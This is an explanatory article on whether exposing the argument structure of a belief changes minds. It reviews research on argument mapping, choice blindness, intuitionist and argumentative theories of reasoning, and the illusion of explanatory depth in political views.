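# Does exposing the rhetorical structure of a belief change anyone's mind?

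## What it means to expose the structure of a belief

People can usually give reasons for a belief, and exposing its structure means setting out each part of their argument so that they, or anyone else, can examine it. Some claims support the conclusion alone, some only in combination, and some are unstated. The wording may also persuade without adding evidence. Logic teachers began drawing arguments as tree diagrams in the nineteenth century. AI systems can now identify the parts of an argument in a newspaper column or a stranger's opinion in seconds.

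Exposing the structure of a belief appeals to teachers and designers because a believer who sees that a premise is weak ought to rely on it less. But the believer may instead patch the premise and hold the conclusion as firmly as before, or may become expert at finding weak premises and look for them only in what opponents say. Researchers have studied the effects on students, survey respondents, believers in conspiracy theories and people who check the work of AI systems. Their findings depend a good deal on what they exposed and what they measured.

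### A belief taken apart

Suppose a resident stands up at a public meeting and says:

> Cars are choking our children. Traffic causes most of the dirty air in the centre, and that air makes people ill. Streets full of people on foot are good for the shops, too. Either we ban cars now or we give up on the centre for good.

Decomposition means breaking this speech into its premises, inferences and rhetorical techniques. The argument follows, along with one objection the resident did not mention.

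- Conclusion: the city should ban private cars from its centre.
  - Because (health):
    - Traffic causes most of the dirty air in the centre.
    - That air makes people ill.
    - Unstated: a ban would get rid of the traffic, and would not just push it into the surrounding streets.
  - Because (trade):
    - Shops earn more in streets full of people on foot.
  - However (access):
    - Some people who cannot walk far would no longer be able to reach the centre.

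An argument map is a diagram whose lines show which claims bear on which. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes the conventions of one mapping program. A green bracket marked "because" groups the claims that make up a reason, a red bracket marked "however" groups the claims that make up an objection, and a dashed border marks an assumption that the argument depends on but the text doesn't state.

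A premise is a claim that someone offers in support of a conclusion. The three health claims are co-premises, which means that they support the ban only when taken together. If the traffic just moved one street over, the ban would not improve anyone's health, even if the air were as harmful as the resident fears. The trade premise stands alone, so a shopkeeper who refutes it leaves the health argument untouched. The objection about access challenges a further assumption, that the ban's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so a person could accept every claim in the speech and still oppose the ban because of it. An analyst could add this assumption to the map, though how many such additions to make is a matter of judgment.

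Two phrases in the speech use rhetorical techniques, which are ways of presenting a claim that make it more persuasive without adding evidence. "Choking our children" is loaded language. "Either we ban cars now or we give up on the centre for good" is a false choice, since the city could also charge drivers a fee or close a few streets. Deleting both phrases doesn't change the map. But neither phrase is evidence against the ban, so a listener who drops the conclusion on noticing them is also making a mistake.

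### Logic, wording and causes

A careful reader can find the logic of an argument and the persuasive techniques in its wording by studying the text, but not the causes of the belief. The resident may favour a ban because a van once knocked her off her bicycle, because all her friends favour one, or because she heard the idea from a party she already votes for. None of this appears in the speech, and she may not know the cause herself. In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber (2011) repeat the philosopher Gilbert Harman's warning that the order in which a mind reaches a conclusion over time need not match the logical order of an argument.

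The classic evidence that people's stated reasons often don't match the causes of their judgments comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and then why. The pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. In another of their studies, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the memorised words doubled the rate of the expected answers (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

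Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice mostly apply a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, so they are right only when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their evidence. Shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected them to avoid looking foolish, and a student who credited some other influence may have been right that it mattered more. The researchers had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

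The demonstration is starker with moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people in a park rate their agreement with twelve moral statements, then used a lightly glued slip of paper to reverse the wording of two of them. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that they should. When the researchers asked for explanations, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just marked. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) did the same with political questions during a Swedish election campaign, and voters caught no more than 22% of the altered replies.

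Researchers now dispute how much people miss. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two experiments with a total of 64 participants, who chose between pictures and then had to justify a choice they had not made. Their pupils widened on the switched trials whether or not they objected, and they often noticed a switch without reporting it. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people in Argentina had less confidence in altered replies even when they accepted them, and that their voting intentions did not shift as they had in Sweden. So people are probably less blind to their own opinions than the park experiment suggests. But the reasons people give can still differ from the causes of their opinions. A participant who noticed the switch and defended the altered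 answer anyway was still giving reasons that had nothing to do with how the original answer came about.

### The case for expecting no change

Haidt (2001) argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that people usually reach a moral verdict first and find reasons for it afterward. If so, refuting those reasons should not change the verdict. His example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception and with no ill effects. Most people condemn it at once and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional harm, which the story has ruled out. Many end by saying that they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is.

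Haidt argues that people judge by fast intuition and then use reasoning to defend the judgment. His title compares the judgment to a dog and the reasoning to its tail. On this view, refuting an opponent's arguments is unlikely to change their mind, just as wagging a dog's tail by hand is unlikely to make the dog happy.

Haidt relies on experiments in which people with strong opinions readily accepted evidence that supported their views and found fault with the rest. Psychologists use two terms to describe this. Motivated reasoning is reasoning guided by a wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. Myside bias is the tendency to find, judge and produce arguments in favour of one's own position. Myside bias does not prove motivated reasoning, since the resident may think of more arguments for a ban simply because her friends repeat them.

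Mercier and Sperber reach a similar expectation through an evolutionary argument. They propose that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade one another and judge one another's attempts at persuasion. A persuader has little use for arguments against her own side, so we should expect her to produce few. If someone who reasons this way learns to take arguments apart, she gains ammunition, meaning arguments or critical skills that she uses only to defend a position she already holds or to attack its opponents.

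In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Those who read only opposing reasons switched more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the differences were consistently small, and participants in every group were more likely to keep their choice than to switch. They also rated the reasons on their own side more favourably. These results suggest that giving people reasons does little to change their minds. They are weaker evidence about decomposition, because the researchers supplied the reasons and did not take apart the ones participants already had.

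### The case for expecting change

The theory also predicts that people judge arguments competently, even though they are biased when producing them, because listeners who could not tell good arguments from bad would be easy to mislead. Mercier and Sperber cite evidence that people can tell the difference. In a 1979 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students heard strong or weak arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students who would have to take the exam responded far more to the strong arguments than to the weak.

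People solve the Wason selection task far more often in groups than alone. They see four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, and must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people working alone get it right, compared with 80% in experiments where people discussed the task in groups. Transcripts show that most participants gave up their first answer only once someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong. Mercier and Sperber (2019) have since remarked that people consistently underestimate how well such exchanges work.

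Unlike the card task, the question of whether to ban cars has no provably correct answer. But parts of the argument for the ban are more like the card task, because they depend on facts, such as whether traffic would move into the surrounding streets. If the argument assumes an answer without stating it, nobody at the meeting thinks to check it. If people respond to reasons, a map could help by showing them such assumptions.

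Haidt's critics think he underrates reasons, even in the kind of cases he used. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) found that participants judged taboo violations like those he used more severely after their attention was drawn to harms that could have occurred but did not. A person who cannot explain her verdict on the siblings may therefore be responding to a good reason, namely that they took a risk. *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* (Fine, 2006) argues that reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgment, and that automatic judgments may themselves result from earlier reasoning.

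The dispute is partly about how often reasoning overrides intuition. Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way past a weak intuition, and that imagining another person's situation can trigger a new one. He would expect the map of the car ban to change the resident's mind mainly if something in it made her feel differently, such as by leading her to picture a neighbour in a wheelchair stranded at the edge of the zone.

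Exposure could also work even if the reasons came after the belief. Mercier and Sperber observe that people who look for arguments and cannot answer a challenge may come to favour the opinion less. A reason that played no part in forming a belief can still help sustain it, so the resident might give up her belief if she lost her reasons, even if they came later.

### What the studies measure

Researchers use different measures to test whether exposure works. Some measure reasoning skill with problems unrelated to the participant's beliefs. Cullen and colleagues, for example, used logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Others measure confidence (how sure a person is) or position on an issue (which side she takes and how far she leans to it). The resident could go from certain to fairly sure and still vote for the ban. Belief change is the general term for any measured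 shift in how strongly someone holds a claim, whether or not it is towards the truth.

Discernment is the ability to tell sound arguments or true claims from unsound or false ones, so a person who merely trusts everything less has not gained any. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend it as the standard for judging interventions against misinformation. Durability is whether an effect persists days or months later. Researchers need to measure it separately because, as Haidt notes, just making people search for the reasons behind an attitude can temporarily change it.

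To compare results across different tests, researchers calculate an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In the study by Cullen and colleagues, students who took a course answered an average of 2.6 more test questions correctly than before, while a comparison group improved by 0.48. The difference is about 2.1 questions and the standard deviation of the gains was about 3, which gives a *d* of 0.71. The same improvement would give a *d* of about 0.5 if the researchers had instead used the standard deviation of the students' scores before the course, which was 4.1 questions.

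When researchers select people for their extreme ratings, those people tend to give less extreme ones the next time, even if nothing has happened in between. This is called regression to the mean, and it can look like an effect where there is none. For example, someone whose agreement with a claim is usually around 6 out of 10 may answer 8 on a given day. If researchers recruit everyone who answered 8 that day, her next answer will probably be lower.

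In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) chose for each participant a statement that the participant had rated 6 or higher, as near to 8 as possible. Participants reflected on the statement, alone or with a chatbot, and immediately rated it again. Ratings fell in every condition, but because every group did some reflecting, we can't tell how much they would have fallen anyway. Participants may have remembered their first rating, which would have kept that fall small, but only a group selected in the same way and not asked to reflect could show this.

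### One reader, twenty arguments

In this invented example, a supporter of the car ban rates the strength of twenty arguments from 0 to 10, before and after a lesson in taking arguments apart. Ten are sound and ten are unsound, and five of each favour the ban. Each rating in the table is an average over five arguments. Discernment is the average for sound arguments minus the average for unsound ones. The side gap is the average for her own side minus the average for the other.

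| | Sound, own side | Sound, other side | Unsound, own side | Unsound, other side | Discernment | Side gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| After, if discernment rises | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| After, if trust falls across the board | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After, if the lesson serves as ammunition | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose the researchers had shown a participant only unsound arguments, and her average rating started at 5. It would fall to 4 if she became more discerning, and to 3 if she came to distrust every argument or marked down only her opponents' arguments. Better discernment, the only good outcome of the three, would look like the weakest effect because it produced the smallest drop.

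Researchers who study false news face the same problem and use signal detection theory, a method borrowed from the psychology of perception. As *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* explains, the method measures the ability to tell true from false separately from a general tendency to call things true or false. That tendency can shift for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In the meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, readers were more sceptical of headlines formatted as social-media posts than of the same kind of headline in plain text.

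A blanket loss of trust is a real risk. Bad News is an online game meant to teach players to recognise misinformation. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed the available experiments on the game. They found that in all but two cases, players had become more likely to call news false but no better at telling which news was false.

*Susceptibility to online misinformation*, which pools 256,337 judgments by 11,561 people, finds that people were more likely to call a headline true when it fit their politics. An overall discernment score can hide this bias. Suppose the supporter of the ban learns to spot fallacies but applies the skill only to her opponents' bad arguments, so that the average for those arguments falls from 4 to 0 and nothing else changes. Her overall discernment rises from 2 to 4, as it does in the good outcome, but it has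 risen from 2 to 6 for her opponents' arguments and stayed at 2 for her own.

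## Argument maps: a Princeton course and a border-wall experiment

Most teachers who use argument maps hope that students will reason better in general, so most research on maps measures reasoning skill. Few researchers have checked whether a map changes anyone's opinion on the issue it maps.

### How to build a map

Suppose a shopkeeper writes to the local newspaper about the proposed car ban:

> The council has lost its mind. Ban cars and half the shops on Mill Street will close. Most of our customers drive here. The traders' association counted them in March. And they won't switch to the bus, because the last one leaves at six.

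To map this letter, a student first looks for the conclusion. The shopkeeper never states it, but the loaded phrase "lost its mind" implies that the council should not go ahead, so the student writes that at the top in plain words. She then splits the rest of the letter into claims that a reader could accept or reject one at a time.

Next she asks what each claim is a reason for. The closures are a reason not to ban cars. The claim that most customers drive is a reason to expect closures, so it goes one level lower. The March count supports that claim, so it goes below it.

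The student tells co-premises from separate reasons by imagining that one claim is false and checking whether the other still supports the claim above. If customers were willing to take the bus, the shops could survive a ban even though most now drive, so she puts the claims about driving and the bus under one bracket.

Finally, she looks for gaps by asking whether someone could accept every claim in a group and still reject the claim above it. A reader could agree that the last bus leaves at six and still expect customers to use it, if they do their shopping in the afternoon. The argument therefore needs a premise about when people shop. With the main gaps filled in, the map looks like this:

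- Conclusion: the council should not ban cars from the centre.
  - Because:
    - If it does, half the shops on Mill Street will close.
      - Because:
        - Most of their customers drive.
          - Because: the traders' association counted them in March.
        - Those customers would not switch to the bus.
          - Because:
            - The last bus leaves at six.
            - Unstated: many of them shop in the evening.
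        - Unstated: they would not walk, cycle or park at the edge of the zone either.
    - Unstated: saving those shops matters more than what the ban would achieve.

Someone who disagrees can attach an objection to any claim on the map. For example, the objection "The association counted on a Saturday" belongs under the claim that most customers drive. In MindMup, the program the Princeton students used, a mapper can also show how strong a reason is by the thickness of its connecting line.

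According to Cullen and colleagues, students keep making the same few mistakes. They put a co-premise underneath the claim it belongs beside, or split co-premises into separate reasons. They also add unnecessary premises and leave out necessary assumptions. A teacher can spot these errors quickly in a map, whereas students can often hide a misunderstanding in a vague paragraph.

*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) describes three common exercises. Students map the argument in a short text, map an argument of their own, or turn a finished map back into prose. Even philosophers can find the first exercise surprisingly difficult. Correcting students' work takes a skilled teacher, and van Gelder considers the shortage of such teachers a major obstacle to wider use.

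### A semester of mapping at Princeton

Cullen and colleagues taught argument mapping to 105 first-year students at Princeton between 2013 and 2017, in seven seminars of fifteen. Each seminar lasted twelve weeks. In a typical three-hour class, students worked in twos and threes on three or four passages of philosophy, such as extracts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", while three instructors walked around and helped. The instructors rarely explained a text, because they wanted students to work out its argument themselves.

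The homework took another five and a half hours a week. For the first four weeks students filled in the blanks in partly finished maps, then began drawing maps from scratch. They brought drafts to a help session and revised them before handing them in. The instructors returned detailed written comments, often with a model map, but gave no grades during the semester because they thought grades would distract students from the comments.

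The comparison group was 56 other first-year students. The researchers could not assign students to the seminar at random, so they filled this group mainly with students who had wanted to join the seminar but found it full. The comparison students took ordinary Princeton courses, with no special training in analysing arguments. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test, at the start of the semester and again 85 days later.

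The seminar students' scores rose by about two questions more than the comparison group's. This difference is the *d* of 0.71 calculated earlier, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.37 to 1.04. Cullen and colleagues compare the improvement to the gap between the median student at a top-ten American law school and the median student at one ranked around thirtieth.

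Part of the seminar students' gain was catching up, since they had averaged 15.9 correct answers on the first test and the comparison group 17.4. They finished only a little over half a question ahead. Students with low first scores tended to gain more, which regression to the mean would produce even without a course. After the researchers adjusted for first scores, the seminar's estimated effect was about 1.5 questions, with an interval from 0.67 to 2.34. This is still a substantial improvement, especially as the test's passages and questions were very different from those in the course.

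The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 essays from a large introductory philosophy course. Both groups did the same reading and wrote on the same topics. A grader who did not know who wrote each essay or what the study was about scored them on nine-point scales for structure, accuracy and understanding. The seminar essays scored higher overall (*d* = 0.87), and the gap was widest for understanding (7.5 against 5.8). But the interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.48, because there were so few essays. The researchers also had no essays from before the course, so the seminar students may have been better at philosophy, or more interested in it, from the start.

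The diagrams may not be responsible for these gains, even if the seminar caused all of them. Its students spent roughly a hundred hours analysing arguments, with expert feedback every week, and the comparison group did nothing similar. The seminar students might have learned as much by writing out premises in numbered lists. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this, and at the time they were running laboratory experiments in which one group learned from diagrams and another from matching prose. According to van Gelder, as of 2015 nobody had run a large trial that randomly assigned students to critical-thinking courses with and without maps.

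### Other courses and other tests

Van Gelder's own evidence comes from the University of Melbourne, where the Reason Project began building courses around argument mapping in the late 1990s. The project developed Reason!Able, the forerunner of Rationale, which is now the mapping tool that appears most often in research. Students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the start and end of the course, and the better score counted for 5% of their mark to encourage effort both times. Their scores rose by around 20% (*d* = 0.87), but there was no comparison group.

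Van Gelder then pooled 26 before-and-after studies of mapping courses, many of them unpublished, and found an average gain of about 0.7. The fifteen courses with the most intensive practice averaged 0.85. A separate meta-analysis had estimated that students gain 0.11 from a semester at university without such a course, so van Gelder attributes a gain of around 0.6 to the mapping courses.

This effect looks large compared with those of other ways of teaching critical thinking. In 2015 Abrami and colleagues pooled 341 results from experiments and quasi-experiments (studies with a comparison but no random assignment) that used standardised tests. *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*, Clearing House Unterricht's summary of the meta-analysis for teachers, reports an average effect of 0.30. At that size, a student who had the teaching would have about a 60% chance of outscoring one who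 had not.

The lack of comparison groups probably explains only a little of the difference. Among the studies that Abrami and colleagues examined, the average effect was 0.39 in before-and-after studies with no comparison group and 0.30 in randomised experiments, according to a Clearing House Unterricht table that accompanies the summary. If mapping studies are similar, a better design would shrink their results somewhat but leave them well above average.

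The teaching around the maps could explain more. Courses that combined discussion, practical problems and individual mentoring had an average effect of 0.57 in the meta-analysis, although only 19 studies tested the combination. The Princeton seminar offered small-group discussion and a lot of individual feedback, so 0.57 is a fairer benchmark for it than 0.30. The seminar's advantage doesn't clearly exceed 0.57. It is about 0.5 when measured against the spread of students' scores before the course, as meta-analysts often do, or a little under 0.4 after adjusting for first scores.

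The choice of test matters even more. Cullen and colleagues cite a project in which students took both the California test and LSAT questions, and gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. Nobody knows exactly why, but the California test has known faults. Its two versions are not equally difficult, and some of their questions are identical or nearly so, which means students may do better the second time because they remember the first. If the same ratio applied to the Melbourne students, their gain of 0.87 would fall to about 0.3, no better than an average critical-thinking course. This is a guess, because those students never took the LSAT questions, but much of mapping's reputation could depend on one test.

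Hitchcock (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, nevertheless concluded that the largest improvements had come mainly from courses built around computer-assisted mapping, while traditional critical-thinking courses had produced only small ones. This ranking is less certain than it looks, because most of the mapping studies used the California test. The Princeton result is better evidence that mapping courses work, because the study used a harder test and had a comparison group.

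Later research has added many studies, but few strong ones. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of mapping in higher education, of which 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Researchers most often measured success with achievement tests or students' maps or essays. Some combined these with surveys, presentations or interviews.

These results measure students' skills or their opinions of the software, so they don't show whether any student changed her mind about a disputed question. Princeton students spent hours analyzing famous arguments about abortion and killing, but Cullen and colleagues did not report whether anyone's views on those subjects changed. The only change of mind they recorded was that four times as many students intended to major in philosophy by the end of the seminar.

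### The border-wall experiment

The most direct test of whether maps affect opinion is a small pilot. Cullen and Sharma, in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, suggest that people judge their opponents' arguments unfairly partly because prose is hard to follow. They compare following an argument in prose to playing chess in one's head. A reader who can't hold all the premises in mind replaces the argument with a simpler version, and her prejudices influence what she leaves out. If so, a map should make her fairer, because she can judge the argument without having to reconstruct it first.

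On this account, part of what looks like myside bias is difficulty with reading. This is more hopeful than Haidt's view, because it is much easier to improve a page's layout than to change people's intuitions.

Cullen and Sharma recruited North Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They knew that its workers leaned liberal, so they chose an argument that most participants would dislike, in favour of a wall along the southern border of the United States. They adapted it from Hrishikesh Joshi's essay "There's no moral difference between a wall and a migrant visa". One group read the argument as prose, and another read the same content as a map that used colour, lines and shapes to show which claims supported which.

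Before reading, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they supported the wall, how morally bad they thought people on the other side were, how confident they were in their own view, and how happy the idea of the wall made them. They knew that their bonus depended on a comprehension quiz. After reading, they repeated these ratings and also judged how intelligent the argument was.

Among participants who read the argument as prose, opponents of the wall rated it as less intelligent than supporters of the wall did, but there was no such gap among those who saw it as a map. Opponents who saw the map rated the argument as more intelligent than opponents who read the prose (*d* = 0.63, interval 0.20 to 1.1).

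Opponents came to think considerably better of the argument, but their position on the wall moved much less, and they remained opposed. On the seven-point scale, opponents who saw the map became 0.28 points more supportive on average, compared with 0.06 for those who read prose. The interval for the difference between the groups just reaches zero. Opponents who saw the map also became 0.21 points happier about the idea of a wall, while those who read prose became slightly less happy.

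To test whether any tidy diagram makes an argument look clever, Cullen and Sharma made a jumbled map by rearranging the claims without regard to logic. The result looked like the original map but contained no argument. Opponents of the wall gave it an average of 3.6 for intelligence and supporters gave it 4.8, a gap much like the one among readers of prose. The jumbled map did not differ reliably from the prose on any measure. If boxes and lines alone had impressed opponents, they should have rated the jumbled map more highly too.

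This check makes the pilot more persuasive than comparing only prose and the map would have, though Cullen and Sharma don't report a direct comparison between the real map and the jumbled one. Only the real map differed reliably from prose, which doesn't show that the two maps differed reliably from each other.

It is also odd that a diagram with no argument in it scored about as well as coherent prose. One explanation, from Cullen and Sharma's theory, is that people who read the prose hardly took in its logic. Another is that many participants were rating how much they liked the conclusion; the supporters who gave 4.8 to a scramble of claims can't have been rating its logic.

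The pilot is too small to settle much. Judging from the reported statistics, the prose and map groups had about 190 people combined, and the jumbled one had just under 90. Cullen and Sharma also examined many outcomes and several subgroups, so at least one result was likely to be significant by chance. For example, opponents who saw the map thought wall supporters less immoral than opponents who read prose did, but only among those who had scored low on a test of whether people question their first intuitions. Cullen and Sharma suggest that the high scorers already guard against bias, but with so many possible subgroups, the result needs to be replicated.

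They planned to repeat the experiment with other arguments and to give some readers a second mental task, which should cancel the benefit of the map if their theory is right. They do not appear to have published a replication or a full paper on the pilot.

Even a successful replication wouldn't show whether maps help people tell good arguments from weak ones. Participants saw only one argument, and a map might also make opponents judge a weak argument more favorably. The jumbled version doesn't rule this out, because it contained no argument, whereas a typical bad argument has a clear structure and a false premise.

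The pilot also showed readers the structure of an opponent's argument rather than of their own belief. A liberal who sees a clearly organized case for the wall learns that her opponents have reasons, but not which of her own reasons are weak.

The closest recent comparison of maps with text concerns trust in AI. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people the reasoning behind an AI's answers. Maps helped them judge when to trust the AI on verbal problems but hindered them on visual ones.

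### Maps that opponents build

In the border-wall pilot, participants read a map someone else had made. Other researchers have asked people who disagree to build one together. Their main tool is the Deliberatorium, an online system where users post questions, possible answers, and arguments for or against them. Each point has one place on the map, so nobody has to repeat it to keep it visible.

*The Medium is the Message* (Klein, 2025) argues that ordinary forums encourage rudeness because people must compete for attention as new posts pile up. Klein randomly assigned people, mostly in Britain, to discuss eight newspaper articles either on a forum or on an argument map in the Deliberatorium, with over 400 participants in each group. A program that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1 gave the forum posts an average of 0.19 and the map posts 0.14. Posts scoring above 0.3 were twice as common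 on the forum.

Klein admits that the program's ratings are crude. It rates a sneer about a "quote unquote expert" as almost harmless. The Deliberatorium also requires users to write questions, answers and arguments, so it may keep out insults only because there is no obvious place for them. A participant could follow the format politely without thinking any better of the other side.

Klein, Spada and Paulson found similar benefits when they asked supporters of a large political party to propose reforms to a national electoral law. Those who used the Deliberatorium found it less intuitive than a forum, but they stayed about as active as forum users, responded to one another more and wrote more respectfully.

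The University of Westminster's *Scholio* describes a field experiment that tested whether such platforms also improve how people feel. It randomly assigned news readers to different commenting systems, including the Deliberatorium and Pol.is, a simpler system in which people comment and respond to others' comments, and the program groups the results. Half the groups of readers were also told to take the perspective of people they disagreed with.

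In *The Effects of Argument Visualization Platforms and Empathy Induction on Emotions*, Morrell, Spada and Smith (2022) found that neither the platforms nor the instructions significantly reduced negative feelings among more than 1,500 participants during the experiment. They think this is probably because the tools were unfamiliar and frustrated people, which may have hidden any benefit. The Princeton students had four weeks of practice with partly finished maps before they drew their own, but a newspaper can't reasonably expect that much preparation from its commenters.

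Negative feelings are different from beliefs, and the Scholio team was interested in more than feelings. In *The Potential of Argument Visualisation Platforms to Promote Humility in Public Discourse*, Morrell, Smith and Spada explain that they also tracked intellectual humility, a willingness to accept that one might be wrong. Someone might become more willing to reconsider a view while feeling just as annoyed with the person who challenged it.

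A classroom study had more encouraging results with a related method. Jauernig, Frantz and Boyse-Peacor (2026), in *Perspective taking through model building*, studied 1,479 students in introductory courses at two American universities. Over a semester, 636 of them completed three assignments in which they modeled opposing perspectives on controversial issues. Unlike argument maps, these causal models show what someone thinks leads to what. In a model of the shopkeeper's view, one arrow would run from "car ban" to "fewer customers" and another from "fewer customers" to "closed shops". Students drew the models with Mental Modeler, an online tool (Jordan, *Promoting systems thinking and perspective-taking in the STEM classroom through modeling*).

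Students who built models did not become more open-minded, but they avoided the declines in perspective-taking, open-minded thinking and intellectual humility that occurred in the comparison group. They were also more likely to regard people with different attitudes as rational. Without the comparison group, the study would have shown no benefit. It is unclear how much the diagrams contributed, since three essays about opposing views might have had the same effect.

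The effect on opinions could even be the opposite. *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* describes three preregistered experiments in which a total of 2,734 people came up with arguments against their own position. This exercise usually makes people more open to the other side, but those who first took the perspective of someone who held the opposing view were less receptive to it and changed their attitudes less. The proposed explanation is that people who imagine an opponent tend to produce arguments that appeal to the opponent's values, which they may not share.

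The two findings are compatible, because a person can see that an opponent is rational without being persuaded. The shopkeeper might draw an accurate model of why the resident wants clean air above all, and conclude that a reasonable person with those priorities would ban cars. He could then notice that his own priorities are different and oppose the ban as firmly as before.

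## Asking people to explain a policy or list their reasons

Learning to draw a good argument map takes weeks, but a person can answer a question about her beliefs in a few minutes. Researchers have asked people to explain step by step how a policy would work, and to say why they support or oppose it. The resident who wants to ban cars could easily list her reasons, but she would have more trouble explaining how the ban would work, because she would have to figure out what drivers will do once the streets close. In 2013, researchers reported that trying to explain a policy this way made people's political positions more moderate. Larger studies have since failed to repeat that result, although the attempt still leaves people thinking they understand the policy less well.

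### The illusion of explanatory depth

People think they understand how things work in far more detail than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. For example, most people believe they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how the item works. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

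People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. A later calculation from two of the original studies gives a *d* of 0.49, a medium-sized effect. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general boastfulness alone doesn't explain the illusion. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total. They preregistered the studies, which means they committed to a plan before collecting the data.

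One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how short-range radio waves carry sound. People also rate their own ability to explain a natural phenomenon more highly when they hear that experts understand it, according to evidence cited in Levy's *Too humble for words* (2023). Both tendencies could affect the resident, who knows what a car ban is for and assumes that a planner has worked out the details.

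### Positions before and after an explanation

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues suspected that people hold extreme positions on complicated policies partly because they overestimate how well they understand them. For *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), they recruited 198 Americans through Mechanical Turk and asked each to explain how two of six policies work. The policies included a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and merit pay for teachers. After giving the explanations, participants lowered their average rating of their own understanding from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

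The researchers measured extremity as the distance between a participant's position and the midpoint of another seven-point scale, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (strongly for or against). Among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some of them may have softened their answers because they felt they should after explaining the policy badly. To check for this, the researchers asked the other 111 people for their positions only after they had explained. Their average extremity was 1.19, compared with 1.41 for the first group before explaining, which works out at a *d* of about 0.3.

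The effect is small, and the second group doesn't entirely remove the worry about politeness. A person who has just written a poor explanation may feel awkward claiming a strong view even if she has no earlier answer to contradict. The extremity score is also a strange measure of better thinking. It would count someone who switched from 6 to 2 as unchanged, and someone who went from strong to mild support for an excellent policy as a success.

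In a second experiment, Fernbach and colleagues tested whether any careful thought about a policy would have the same effect. They asked 47 people to explain how policies work and 65 to list their reasons for supporting or opposing them. Explaining again made positions more moderate, while listing reasons did not change how extreme they were on average. But the evidence that the two tasks differed was fragile. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes (*d* ≈ 0.4), and with so few participants it was almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

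In the third experiment, 92 people explained a policy or listed their reasons, then received a bonus of 20 cents. They could keep it, turn it down, or donate it to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among those who started with the strongest views, people who listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who explained. Fernbach and colleagues concluded that explaining made people less willing to give. But since everyone did one task or the other, it's also possible that listing reasons made them more willing.

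### The replications

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment with 306 people and again with 405, and ran versions of the third with 343. All three studies were preregistered, and their samples were roughly three to four times as large as the originals. If the true difference between explaining and listing reasons were *d* = 0.4, a study of 306 people split evenly between the tasks would detect it more than 90% of the time.

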